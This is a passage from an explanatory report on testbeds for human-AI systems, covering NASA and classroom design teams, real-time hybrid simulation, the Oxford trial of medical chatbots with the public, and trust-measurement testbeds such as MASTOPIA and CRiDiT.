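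*Analytical representativeness* concerns generalizing from one real case to similar cases. The researcher now suspects that engineers call a colleague when they don't trust the database. She chooses a few companies where engineers trust it and a few where they don't, and interviews some engineers in each. If engineers in the high-trust companies resemble one another and differ from those in the low-trust companies, this supports her theory. She can then extend it to high-trust and low-trust companies she never visited. Because she didn't choose the companies at random, the extension is only as good as her argument that trust is the feature that matters.

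*Ecological representativeness* concerns whether an artificial setting can stand for the real one. For example, a researcher studying how engineers come to trust an information source might bring them into a laboratory, give them design tasks that require outside information, and vary the signs that a database is reliable. Even with careful sampling, this can fail, because engineers from a company with a bad database may assume that any database is out of date, whatever signs they see. Szajnfarber and colleagues suggest recruiting engineers from companies with good and bad databases in realistic proportions, so that their own experience serves as the cue. Students would lack that experience. However, the more closely an experiment fits one group's habits, the less it may reveal about other groups.

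A large sample helps only with the statistical step. If half of the engineers in a laboratory experiment call a colleague, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 participants and about 1 point with 10,000. But if being in the laboratory makes engineers 20 points more likely to call, the larger experiment will still overestimate the rate outside the laboratory by about 20 points.

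Suppose the clinic's testers watch 20 doctors use the assistant in mock appointments. To draw any conclusions about a chain of clinics, they need all three steps: they have to assume that these doctors are typical of their own clinic, that doctors behave in mock appointments much as they do in real ones, and that the other clinics are similar in whatever affects the result.

### Student engines and NASA spacecraft

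Researchers can rarely check the ecological step, because they build a model world when the real one is hard to observe. Chaudhari, Gralla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Representative Model Worlds to Study Socio-Technical Phenomena*, had data from both. The real setting was NASA's Mission Design Lab, where a team of experts produces a spacecraft concept in a week. The researchers wanted to know how communication within such a team is affected by whether designers choose from catalogues of ready-made options or search freely with a simulation tool, and by whether everyone can see the current values of the shared design variables. They could observe the lab but not experiment on it, so they built a smaller version in a university classroom.

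| | NASA lab | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Experts in their disciplines | Undergraduate engineering students |
| Task | Spacecraft concept that meets its requirements | Engine with low mass and a high safety factor |
| Size | 12 disciplines, 32 design variables | 5 components, 10 design variables |
| Time | Four working days | About half an hour |
| Communication | Mostly face to face | One-to-one text chat and a shared screen |
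| Coordination | Team leader and systems engineers | Shared screen only |
| Reward | Salary and career | $10 to $20 each, depending on the team's result |

Almost everything in the table differs, but Chaudhari and colleagues tried to keep the features they expected to make designers talk to each other. Some pairs of engine parts depended heavily on each other and others hardly at all, as in a spacecraft. Each student had the tools for only one part, so nobody could design the engine alone, and everyone on a team earned the same amount. The researchers also tried to make the engine about as hard for the students as a spacecraft is for NASA's engineers.

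The researchers compared patterns rather than raw counts because an interaction at NASA was a whole conversation, while in the classroom it was a single message or one use of the shared screen. They first tested whether pairs of designers with more variables in common also communicated more. At NASA, each additional shared variable went with 1.39 more interactions, and the number of shared variables accounted for 30% of the variation between pairs. In the two classroom conditions with catalogues, the slopes were 3.97 and 4.14, and shared variables accounted for 30% and 33% of the variation. The different units make the slopes hard to compare, but the relationship was about equally strong in both settings. It was weaker without catalogues, where the slope fell to 1.91, or to 0.42 when students could also see one another's values, though this last slope could be due to chance (*p* = 0.1).

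Next they followed communication over time, using the ratio

*F = interactions between tightly coupled pairs / all interactions*

At NASA, *F* started between 0.7 and 0.8 and rose to about 0.9 near the end. Among the students, it stayed close to 1 for the first four or five minutes, then fell, and from about the fifteenth minute stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. Chaudhari and colleagues think the students at first talked only where the instructions listed links between parts, and needed time to learn what else mattered. They recommend a *burn-in* period, in which subjects get used to the task before the measurements count.

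Some of this agreement came from the shared screen. When the researchers left out the screen, along with the systems engineer and the customer at NASA, the students' *F* dropped to about 0.5 while NASA's stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. The screen was a poor substitute for a systems engineer, who can notice that two people should talk and bring them together. NASA's disciplines also differed slightly but measurably in how central they were to the team's communication, but the students' roles did not.

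The researchers concluded that the classroom preserved two of the four features they examined: designers needed to communicate, and they communicated more where parts depended on each other. They considered the way experts deal with these dependencies only partly preserved, and the roles of particular disciplines not preserved. These were qualitative judgements by the people who built the classroom version. To split the pairs into two groups of similar size, the researchers set the threshold for "tightly coupled" at 16 shared variables for the spacecraft but at one for the engine. Similar values of *F* are therefore weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they appear.

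In the experiment, catalogues increased communication and matched it better to the technical dependencies. Showing everyone the shared values had no apparent effect on how much people communicated. Chaudhari and colleagues think the first result would probably hold at NASA, but they recommend more research before applying the second.

The first result deserves more caution than they show. Most of NASA's disciplines work from catalogues, so the NASA data can support the classroom version only in its catalogue conditions. The comparison also needs data on the same experts searching freely, which nobody had. Testers of a new AI system have the same difficulty. They want to know how the clinic will run with the assistant, but they can check a testbed only against the clinic as it runs today.

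The result also applies only to NASA's design lab. That lab is itself a model of ordinary spacecraft projects, and Szajnfarber and colleagues doubt that it represents communication in those projects.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude more broadly that a study should match the behaviour that subject, task and context produce together, rather than each of the three separately. Giving the students the real spacecraft task would have been more realistic, but the students would probably have behaved less like NASA's engineers. A testbed for the clinic could go wrong in the same way if it gave medical students the clinic's hardest cases.

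They hope that researchers will find scaling rules for teams like those for wind tunnels. Air flows around a small model much as it does around the full-sized aircraft if both have the same Reynolds number, which is air density times speed times length, divided by viscosity. A quarter-sized model therefore needs air that is four times as fast or four times as dense. Teams have no equivalent number. Chaudhari and colleagues calculate that detecting a correlation as strong as NASA's takes about 19 pairs, or roughly seven disciplines. Their teams had six disciplines, if the screen counts as one. This calculation gives the team size needed to detect the pattern, but it doesn't show whether a small team behaves like a large one.

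### Hybrid simulation

Earthquake engineers use *hybrid simulation* to test part of a structure as if the rest were there. They put one part, such as a building joint, in the laboratory and simulate the rest on a computer. The physical part is usually the one they find hard to describe mathematically. Szajnfarber and Verma cite this method as a precedent in their proposal for a national testbed.

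For a building with a single floor, the equation of motion is

*m a + c v + r = −m a_g*

Here *m* is the mass of the floor, *v* and *a* are its velocity and acceleration relative to the ground, *c* is the damping, *r* is the restoring force with which the structure resists being displaced, and *a_g* is the acceleration of the ground. The engineers split the restoring force into a computed part and a part that they measure on the real specimen:

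*r = r_computed + r_measured*

The test then repeats four operations at every time step:

1. The computer reads the ground acceleration from an earthquake record and solves the equation for the floor's next displacement, *x*.
2. It sends this displacement to an actuator, a powered ram that moves the specimen by that amount.
3. A sensor measures the force with which the specimen resists.
4. The computer enters the measured force in the equation, calculates the rest of the restoring force from its model, and moves on to the next step.

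According to *Substructurability* (Terkovics, Neild and colleagues, 2016), the early version of this method moved the specimen slowly, so effects that depend on speed could appear only in the computed part. Testing those effects on the real part requires the exchange between the specimen and the computer to run in real time. *Development of a Real-Time Hybrid Experimental System Using a Shaking Table* (Horiuchi, Inoue and Konno) describes running the experiment and the computer simulation simultaneously, with a shaking table as the actuator.

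### How a delay can make a stable structure look unstable

In real time, the exchange is always slightly late because the actuator takes time to move, the controller samples its signals at intervals, and the computer takes time to calculate. The specimen therefore responds to where the floor was a moment ago.

Take a floor with a mass of 1,000 kg on a real spring with a stiffness *k* of 100,000 N/m, which supplies the whole restoring force. The floor swings about 1.6 times a second. The computed damping is 400 N s/m, or 2% of the amount that would stop it from oscillating at all. If the spring's force arrives *d* seconds late, and *d* is short compared with one swing, then

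*r_measured = k x(t − d) ≈ k x − k d v*

The extra term is proportional to velocity, just as damping is, but has the opposite sign. Putting it into the equation of motion gives

*m a + (c − k d) v + k x = −m a_g*

The delay subtracts *kd* from the damping. With a delay of 4 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time one swing takes, *kd* is 100,000 × 0.004 = 400 N s/m, which cancels the damping. With 10 milliseconds, the net damping is −600 N s/m and each swing is about 20% larger than the last, whereas the real structure would come to rest after the same push.

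This happens because the spring's force lags the floor's movement, which adds energy to the motion. While the floor moves outwards, the force corresponds to an earlier, smaller displacement and resists too little. On the way back, it corresponds to an earlier, larger displacement and pushes too hard.

A test can also be badly wrong without becoming unstable. In this example, a 2-millisecond delay halves the damping, so steady shaking at the floor's natural frequency would make the floor in the test swing twice as far as the real one.

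Wallace, Sieber and colleagues (2005), in *Delay differential equation models for real-time dynamic substructuring*, derived the same limit, *d = c/k*, and checked it on a real rig. They tested a physical spring with a stiffness of 2,250 N/m and simulated the rest of the system, including a damping of 15 N s/m. The formula gives a limit of 6.67 milliseconds, and a more exact calculation gives 6.77. Their actuator had a delay of 9.4 milliseconds, so the uncorrected test would have been unstable. To correct for the delay, they fitted a curve through the last 12 computed positions and sent the actuator the position forecast for 9.4 milliseconds ahead. The motion then stayed close to that of the complete system, except where the actuator changed direction. When they shortened the forecast to 2.6 milliseconds, leaving a delay of 6.8, the oscillations slowly grew, as the theory predicts.

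Forecasting too far ahead has the opposite effect and adds damping. Wallace and colleagues suggest doing this on purpose at the start of a difficult test, because it gives a margin of safety, though it makes the test somewhat less accurate. When the test is meant to show whether a structure is safe, forecasting too far ahead is the more dangerous error, because the structure looks steadier than it is and nothing in the laboratory goes visibly wrong.

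### Where to put the boundary

Terkovics and colleagues found that the delay a test can tolerate depends strongly on where the boundary between the real and computed parts lies. In the simple case, this follows from the formula *d = c/k*, because *k* is the stiffness of the tested part only. If the real spring supplied a tenth of the floor's stiffness and the computer supplied the rest, the delay limit would rise from 4 milliseconds to about 40, although the complete structure would be the same.

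In more complicated structures, a longer delay can make an unstable test stable. Terkovics and colleagues analyzed two masses connected by springs, with no damping. For one set of values, they calculated that the test would be unstable at short delays, stable when the delay was between about 18% and 29% of the lower unit's natural period, and unstable again just beyond that. The delay a test can tolerate also depends on the method. *A novel real-time aeroelastic hybrid simulation system of section model wind tunnel* (2025) describes a wind-tunnel version that stayed close to the reference result in numerical tests with delays of up to 0.1 seconds.

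A testbed with people in it can produce similar errors at the boundary between its real and simulated parts. For example, real doctors might see patients in mock consulting rooms while a computer simulates the waiting room and shows them the length of the queue. In the real clinic this display is always current, but in the testbed it updates once an hour, so the doctors hurry after the queue has shrunk and take their time after it has grown. The testers may then blame the AI assistant for surges in waiting times that the delayed display caused.

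The designer should therefore look closely at any place where real people react to simulated events and the simulation reacts back. The timing of the simulation's responses matters as well as their content. If the simulated laboratory returns blood tests at once instead of the next day, the doctors may order more of them and rely less on the assistant. Sometimes it is better to move the boundary between the real and simulated parts, for example by having a real receptionist run the queue.

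### Where the analogy weakens

Wallace and colleagues could compare their hybrid test with the complete system because they had chosen a spring whose behaviour they could calculate. No known equation predicts what people do, so nobody can calculate how a doctor would have acted in the real clinic and subtract the difference. The correction for delay also depends on predicting behaviour. Twelve recent positions are enough to predict where a swinging mass will be in 9 milliseconds, but a doctor's last twelve decisions are a much poorer guide to the next one.

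The boundary is also harder to describe. In these tests, displacement and force pass between the two parts. But when a nurse hands a patient over to a doctor, the doctor interprets the nurse's words and tone of voice in light of how often this nurse has been right before, so a designer has no short list of signals to reproduce.

People also learn during a test. The engineering students changed how they communicated within fifteen minutes, and a doctor who has seen the assistant fail once will approach the next case differently. Testers can't return the doctor to an earlier state and start over, whereas an engineer can repeat a test on an undamaged spring under the same conditions. People react to being tested, too. A doctor who knows somebody is recording every decision may check the assistant's suggestions more carefully than usual, which would make the whole system look safer than it is.

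Finally, engineers choose the real part by computing what they understand and testing what they don't. This rule is hard to follow in the clinic, where it would mean using real patients, nurses and managers as well as real doctors, and simulating little except the equipment and the appointment book. Many designers will want to simulate some of those people, perhaps with language models, but nobody understands them well enough to do so with confidence. Designers can still learn from hybrid simulation to look for errors at the boundary, but they have no equivalent of *c/k* for judging how large an error they can accept.

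Biology has a precedent that does not depend on an equation of motion. Szajnfarber and Verma note that biologists have guidelines for which questions a cell line, a rat or a clinical trial can answer. A cell line, a population of cells that a laboratory keeps growing, can show whether a compound harms a certain type of cell. A rat can show what happens when a whole body absorbs and breaks down the compound. Only a trial can show whether patients get better. A compound that kills tumour cells in a dish may never reach the tumour in a patient, so success with cells justifies further testing but not prescribing the compound.

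Clinical trials also account for people's reactions to being tested. Researchers can give one group a dummy pill, so that both groups have similar expectations and the difference between them comes from the drug. Researchers would find this harder to do when testing the clinic's assistant, because a doctor can see whether it is on the screen.

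## Laboratory experiments: the same model alone and with people

In a trial of an AI assistant, the control group can use whatever help they would have used without it, instead of a placebo. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial with members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint April 2025; *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They also gave the same language models the same medical cases to solve alone. The comparison shows how far a model's score can fall when a person has to describe the problem to it and act on the reply.

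### Ten medical cases

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, through a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to the control group, and balanced the groups to resemble the UK population. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through at most two cases, which gave 600 answers per group.

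Three doctors wrote the ten cases. In one, a student develops a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each case until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

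When the models worked alone, each received the full text of every case with the same two questions, and answered 60 times per case.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition named, participants using the model | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
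| Right course of action, participants using the model | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a chatbot. If a third of the chatbot users named one, that means about 47% of the control group did. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

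Part of the fall from 95% to 34% may come from the scoring, which did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list was more likely to contain a match. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model alone may well have named more. The choice of a course of action gives a fairer comparison because participants and models both had to pick one option. Models working alone averaged 56.3% on this choice, at least 12 points better than their users, though for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance.

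### Where the correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions each model mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. Accuracy therefore dropped roughly 26 percentage points before the model made its suggestions and at least 34 more between those suggestions and the participant's final answer. A participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about twice as well.

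The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and case, to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones case didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

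The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused its reply on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave both part of a US telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

The most alarming example concerns bleeding around the brain. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. That detail may explain much of the difference, though Bean and colleagues present the two answers as inconsistent responses to similar messages. The advice to rest was dangerous either way, and a doctor would have asked how the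 headache began.

Participants chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

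A product could reduce both losses by having its software ask a fixed set of questions before the model suggests anything, and then put the most dangerous possibility first. The trial tested ordinary chat windows, so its results are weak evidence of how well people would do with a product designed to reduce these losses.

Participants who used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

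### Two cheaper tests

Running a trial with over a thousand people is expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted its results. They added these checks after registering the trial's plan, so the checks are more exploratory than the main comparison.

The first test was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their ten cases. In 56 of 60 comparisons, a model did better on the questions than its users had done on the matching case. In several, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so the benchmark results were also a poor guide to which cases users would find difficult.

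This last finding is based on small numbers of questions, with only six about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. A single tinnitus question changes a model's score by 17 points, and this noise could hide a real relationship. The comparison was also between illnesses, and the trial included only three models, so nobody can tell from it whether MedQA would rank medical chatbots correctly.

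The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, described the case in everyday language, chatted with one of the three models and answered the two questions. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

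The researchers then fitted a line to predict people's accuracy on each case from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that if the simulation scored 10 points higher on one case than on another, people would also score 10 points higher on average. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not appear to help predict which cases people would find easier.

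The first three slopes are weaker evidence against the simulation than they seem. If the simulated patients scored 0% on five cases and 100% on the other five, while people scored 30% on the first five and 60% on the rest, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulation had separated the hard cases from the easy ones perfectly. A tester could still use such a simulation to find the cases that need attention, but not to estimate people's scores. The trial had too few cases to show whether this applies here, and it tried only one simulated patient with one set of instructions.

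### Newer models

All three models date from 2024, and companies have since released several generations of better ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether their users will also do better. A more capable model might ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions, which would help at both points where answers were lost. But the models in the trial already named a relevant condition almost every time when they had the full case, so more medical knowledge could add little.

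A later study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), tested five models without human participants on 17 cases, each written in several ways. The models chose the right level of urgency in 68.0% of runs with a structured description, 66.1% with a realistic patient message and 61.2% with a minimal one. Letting the models answer more naturally, without the constrained format, raised the last two figures by 5.9 and 6.9 points. A model's score when tested alone therefore depends on how the case is written and how the model is allowed to answer. Cutting the description to a minimum lowered accuracy by about 7 points, which suggests that missing details still matter, although these cases were different from those in the Oxford trial.

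*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) had better results with AI agents built to help patients prepare for a medical appointment. In a check using only each participant's first session, the agents' help was rated comprehensive in the clinical evaluation 66.7% of the time, compared with 49.4% in the control group. Medical safety did not differ significantly. This suggests that a product designed for a specific task can help, but preparing for an appointment is safer than deciding whether to make one, because a doctor still sees the patient.

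### When people and AI do better together

The Oxford trial fits a pattern that researchers had already found in other kinds of work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. To put results from different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*:

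*g = J × (mean score of the combination − mean score of the better one alone) / standard deviation*

The standard deviation is pooled across the two groups, and *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, an average result for the combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of results for the better one alone.

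This comparison is demanding because *g* is negative whenever a doctor with an AI assistant does worse than the assistant alone, even if the assistant improves the doctor's performance. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors diagnosed slightly better with a language model than without one, but worse than the model by itself.

Combinations gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better. The earlier clinic example suggests why. The assistant made 10 errors in 100 cases and the doctor 20, with 4 in common. That leaves 22 cases in which only one of them was right, the assistant in 16 and the doctor in 6. To match the assistant's 10 errors, the doctor has to side with the right answer in 16 of the 22, and a doctor who tends to keep to her own opinion will fall well short. If the two error rates are swapped, the doctor gets 16 of the 22 right just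 by keeping to her own opinion, and every time she correctly gives way to the assistant, the combination improves on both.

This explanation is plausible but not established. The experiments in which people were better than the AI also differed from the others in their tasks and participants, and these differences might account for part of the pattern.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) continues this work with AI agents that find new experiments, extract the results and update the average with minimal human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it estimates *g* at −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so the result is only weak evidence that combinations have become worse. The figure could also fall even if combinations improve. For example, if the AI alone improves by 20 points and the people using it improve by 10, the gap between them widens.

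### Changing who decides first

An average over many experiments doesn't show how people and AI divided the work. In INCOSE's special issue, Singh and Szajnfarber examined this division with the newer version of their minefield simulation, in which a human, an AI classifier or both judge whether the road ahead contains a mine. They combined seven ways of making this judgement with three ways of choosing a detour to get the 21 arrangements mentioned earlier. The table describes the seven ways of judging a road and how well each worked when the terrain changed.

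| Who judges the road | Rule | When the terrain changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | The human decides | Among the most robust |
| AI only | The AI decides | Large changes in mines hit |
| Split by terrain | Human on grass and rock, AI on swamp, sand and woodland | Highly variable |
| AI proposes, human approves | The human redoes the task if the AI's confidence is too low | Among the most sensitive |
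| Human first | The AI steps in if the human is unsure, and the more confident answer wins | Among the most robust |
| AI first | The human steps in if the AI is unsure, and the more confident answer wins | Among the most sensitive |
| Both judge | The human's answer wins unless the AI is clearly more confident | At neither extreme |

The "human first" and "AI first" rows use the same human, the same AI and nearly the same rule, and differ mainly in who judges the road first. Yet "human first" was among the most robust arrangements and "AI first" among the most fragile. In the simulation, the human's accuracy ranges from 65% to 85% across all terrains and the AI's from 55% to 85%, so starting with the human makes the result depend more on the judge whose accuracy varies less. Robust arrangements were not always the fastest or safest on a particular terrain, so a designer who knows where the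 vehicle will operate might choose differently from one who doesn't.

Singh and Szajnfarber also enlarged the map from 5 by 5 points to 15 by 15 and ran the simulation 5,000 times at each size. To model fatigue, they made the simulated human slightly less accurate and more willing to accept the AI's answer after every decision. On larger maps, vehicles hit more mines when the human did all the judging or approved the AI's proposals, while the results for the AI alone stayed steady. Splitting the work by terrain still worked fairly well, although it had done badly when the whole map became a single terrain, which left nothing to split.

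The simulation's rules determine much of its result. Because the simulated humans are programmed to tire, arrangements that depend on them get worse over time. The rules also assume, optimistically, that a human is always available and that both human and AI know exactly how likely they are to be right. Participants in the Oxford trial knew far less about their own accuracy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that whether a human-AI team outperforms AI alone depends on the task. Singh and Szajnfarber cite work by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in which AI alone beat both people and the human-AI team at spotting fake reviews. The same arrangement of human and AI beat either working alone at classifying birds.

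### Measuring trust with MASTOPIA

The Oxford trial asked only a few questions about trust, at the end. Other researchers have built testbeds that mainly measure trust. *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes MASTOPIA, a testbed at Arizona State University. Participants play intelligence analysts trying to find a terrorist threat in hundreds of news documents, and a language model helps them search and summarise.

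The researchers vary the assistant's *responsivity*, or how far it supports the person's needs and expectations beyond carrying out the task. A responsive assistant might notice that the user has missed something, or adapt to how the user works. Participants rate responsivity on a questionnaire called MATRIX, whose 23 items fall into six groups, including communication, collaboration and anticipation. For each item, they say how useful the behaviour would be, how often it occurred and how good it was.

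The planned experiment will divide 110 participants from the general population between an assistant with high responsivity and one with low. It will test how responsivity relates to performance and trust, and whether people's behaviour during the task can predict it. Lee and colleagues have reported only pilot findings. Participants gave the more responsive assistant higher scores, which also varied less. The items were easier to interpret after the researchers reworded them for the task. They also found signs that participants were copying and pasting responses.

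The pilot shows that participants notice the difference the researchers built in, but not yet that they find the threat more often or trust the assistant more appropriately. An assistant that anticipates what people want could also win their trust when its answers are wrong. To find out if trust is appropriate, the experiment would need to vary the assistant's accuracy as well as its responsivity, and check whether trust follows accuracy. The copying could also be a problem, because if participants paste in the assistant's text without reading the documents, their results will mostly reflect how good the model is.

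### CRiDiT: comparing trust with trustworthiness

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, try to measure both trust and trustworthiness while a person works with a chatbot. Fifteen participants did hiring, financial or legal tasks, with five people in each field. A hidden observer inserted flaws and corrections into the conversation, and the system logged 144 steps in all. At every step it calculated the gap

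*Δ = H − M*

*H* is an estimate of the person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on whether the person accepted the last answer, and less on ratings such as how reliable the answer seemed. *M* is an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness on the same scale, based on the observer's record of good and bad events. If *H* exceeds *M* by more than a set threshold, the system counts this as too much trust. If *H* falls below *M* by more than the same amount, it counts as too little. In either case the system shows the user a warning, and it may also change the instructions to the model.

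One person with no legal background did a legal task. The first flaw lowered *M* from 0.925 to 0.730, but the participant's trust (*H*) then rose to 0.876. A second flaw lowered *M* to 0.492, which widened the gap between *H* and *M* to 0.384, well above the legal threshold of 0.06. At the next step, *H* fell to 0.650.

Some of that large gap came from timing. The system lowers *M* when the observer records a flaw, before the participant sees the answer, but it can update *H* only after the participant rates that answer. The log therefore shows too much trust for one step even if the participant notices the flaw at once. The testbed can produce an error that looks like a property of the system under test, as the delayed actuator does in a hybrid simulation.

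Ding and colleagues identify three ways in which CRiDiT failed to do what they had designed it for. The first is the starting value of *M*, which they took from the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They divided their belief about the chatbot into 0.85 for "trustworthy", 0 for "untrustworthy" and 0.15 for "undecided", and counted half of the undecided part:

*M = 0.85 + 0.15 / 2 = 0.925*

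The 15 participants' starting trust ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all of them were diagnosed as having too little trust before they had used the chatbot. But the benchmark score was not evidence of how well the model would do on these tasks, so there was no reason to think that anyone's trust was too low.

The second problem is the threshold. The researchers made it strictest for legal work, where they considered the risk highest, and expected the system to intervene most often there. Instead, it intervened least often there, on 64.0% of legal steps compared with 82.2% of financial ones, because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller. The third problem is the choice of remedy. When a person trusted the chatbot too much, the system was supposed to explain the model's limits. Its explanations mostly added context instead, and they narrowed the gap on only 1 of 4 occasions, while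 corrections to the chatbot's answer narrowed it on all 6.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because a correction counts as good evidence about the chatbot, which automatically raises *M* and shrinks the gap even if the person has learned nothing. On three of the six occasions, the person's trust rose as well. The observer also decided how serious each flaw was, so *M* reflects that observer's opinion, and there is no independent measure of the chatbot's quality.

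In 16 of 25 cases, participants' estimated trust did not change when the chatbot's quality dropped. A standing warning to check the output carefully, shown without any other intervention, had no effect on 21 of the 26 steps where people trusted the chatbot too much. These figures can't be generalised, because there were only 15 participants and they could see the system's trust scores as they worked. But a clinic that plans to rely on a similar warning should test it first.

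### What the Trusted AI Challenge recorded

The student competition described earlier, in which teams guided troops through a minefield, treated trust as a design problem. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Meno and Saliba, 2025) lists three rounds: a concept, a working prototype, and a harder version with more agents, in which deaths were possible. Judges rated each team from 1 to 7 on twelve statements, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores. To avoid academic bias, they counted only scores from the sponsor and industry judges.

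The teams' own measures may prove more useful than the ranking. The University of Virginia's team calculated how often its ground vehicle moved into squares where the mine detector was less than 50% accurate. An operator can use this to judge whether the whole system avoids relying on the detector where it is weak, which the detector's accuracy alone can't show. Unlike CRiDiT's measure, this one doesn't depend on an observer's opinion, because the organisers had built the simulated terrain and the detector's true accuracy was available.

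Purdue's team had its system learn from experience when to use the human expert and when to use the AI. It came to favour the human on rocky and swampy ground and the AI on sand and in woodland. Singh and Szajnfarber worked from the same challenge, but they assign swamp to the AI in their rule for splitting the work by terrain. Such rules may therefore hold only within one simulation.

The competition did not show whether operators would trust these designs to the right degree. Meno and Saliba leave to future work how to measure the loss and recovery of trust, how systems fail when something disturbs them, and whether teams would do better if they could inspect and modify the detectors.

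### Cause, stakes and time

Random assignment is the main strength of the Oxford trial. If people had chosen their own source of help, those who knew least about medicine might have preferred the chatbot, and their poor results could have reflected their lack of knowledge rather than the chatbot's effect. Between 20 and 30 people dropped out of each group after starting, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The trial therefore supports the causal claim that giving these people these chatbots, instead of leaving them to their usual sources, made them worse at naming relevant conditions.

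The study doesn't establish the reasons for this result, because it didn't randomly assign participants to write incomplete messages, and the researchers read only 30 of the conversations. A follow-up could give everyone the same model and randomly require half of them to answer a fixed set of questions first. If that group did better, the missing information would be part of the cause. CRiDiT's remedies also need a randomized test, because its observer often stepped in just after a person's trust had fallen, when trust might have recovered anyway.

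Laboratory participants also have less at stake than real patients. Those in the Oxford trial received £2.25 and had no symptoms, which raises the problem of ecological representativeness discussed in the previous section. It is hard to guess whether real patients would do better or worse. People who are ill know where it hurts without looking it up in a text, and they have a strong reason to read the reply carefully, but they may also be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests only after chatbots have succeeded with written cases.

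Most of these experiments were also short. A participant who handles two cases in a row has no time to learn which questions a chatbot answers badly, or to stop checking its answers after months of good ones. Experience could narrow or widen the gap between the model and its users, and an experiment this short can't show which.

Organisations are even harder to reproduce in the laboratory. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* classifies testbeds partly by how much team members depend on one another. At the low end, members work separately and someone adds up the results. In the middle, neighbouring members pass work back and forth, much as participants and chatbots exchanged messages in the Oxford trial. At the high end, all members diagnose and solve problems together, as clinic staff sometimes must.

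Some effects appear only at the level of the organisation. Participants in the Oxford trial who used GPT-4o tended to rate their cases as slightly more urgent than the control group did, though the researchers did not consider the difference significant. Such a shift hardly matters for one patient, and it might help, since people generally underestimated urgency. But if millions of people became slightly more likely to go to hospital, emergency departments would fill up, waiting times would grow and staff would have to change whom they treat first. The trial could not measure these effects because each participant decided alone about an imaginary illness.

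## Simulation: artificial users, many agents and the question of scale

Testers can't recruit a million patients to find out whether slightly more urgent advice from a chatbot would fill emergency departments, but they can simulate them. The simulated patients can be programs that follow fixed rules or *agents* that use a language model to read about their situation and choose what to do. The results are useful only if the simulated patients behave enough like real ones. If fifty patients would be enough to show the same effect, testers might be able to use real people instead.

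### How many participants a testbed needs

Small simulations give noisy results. *GenSim* (2024), which describes a platform for up to 100,000 agents, reports that small runs fluctuated too much to be reproducible. Testers can fairly easily reduce this noise by repeating a small run many times and averaging the results, but that doesn't help when a small group works differently from a large one.

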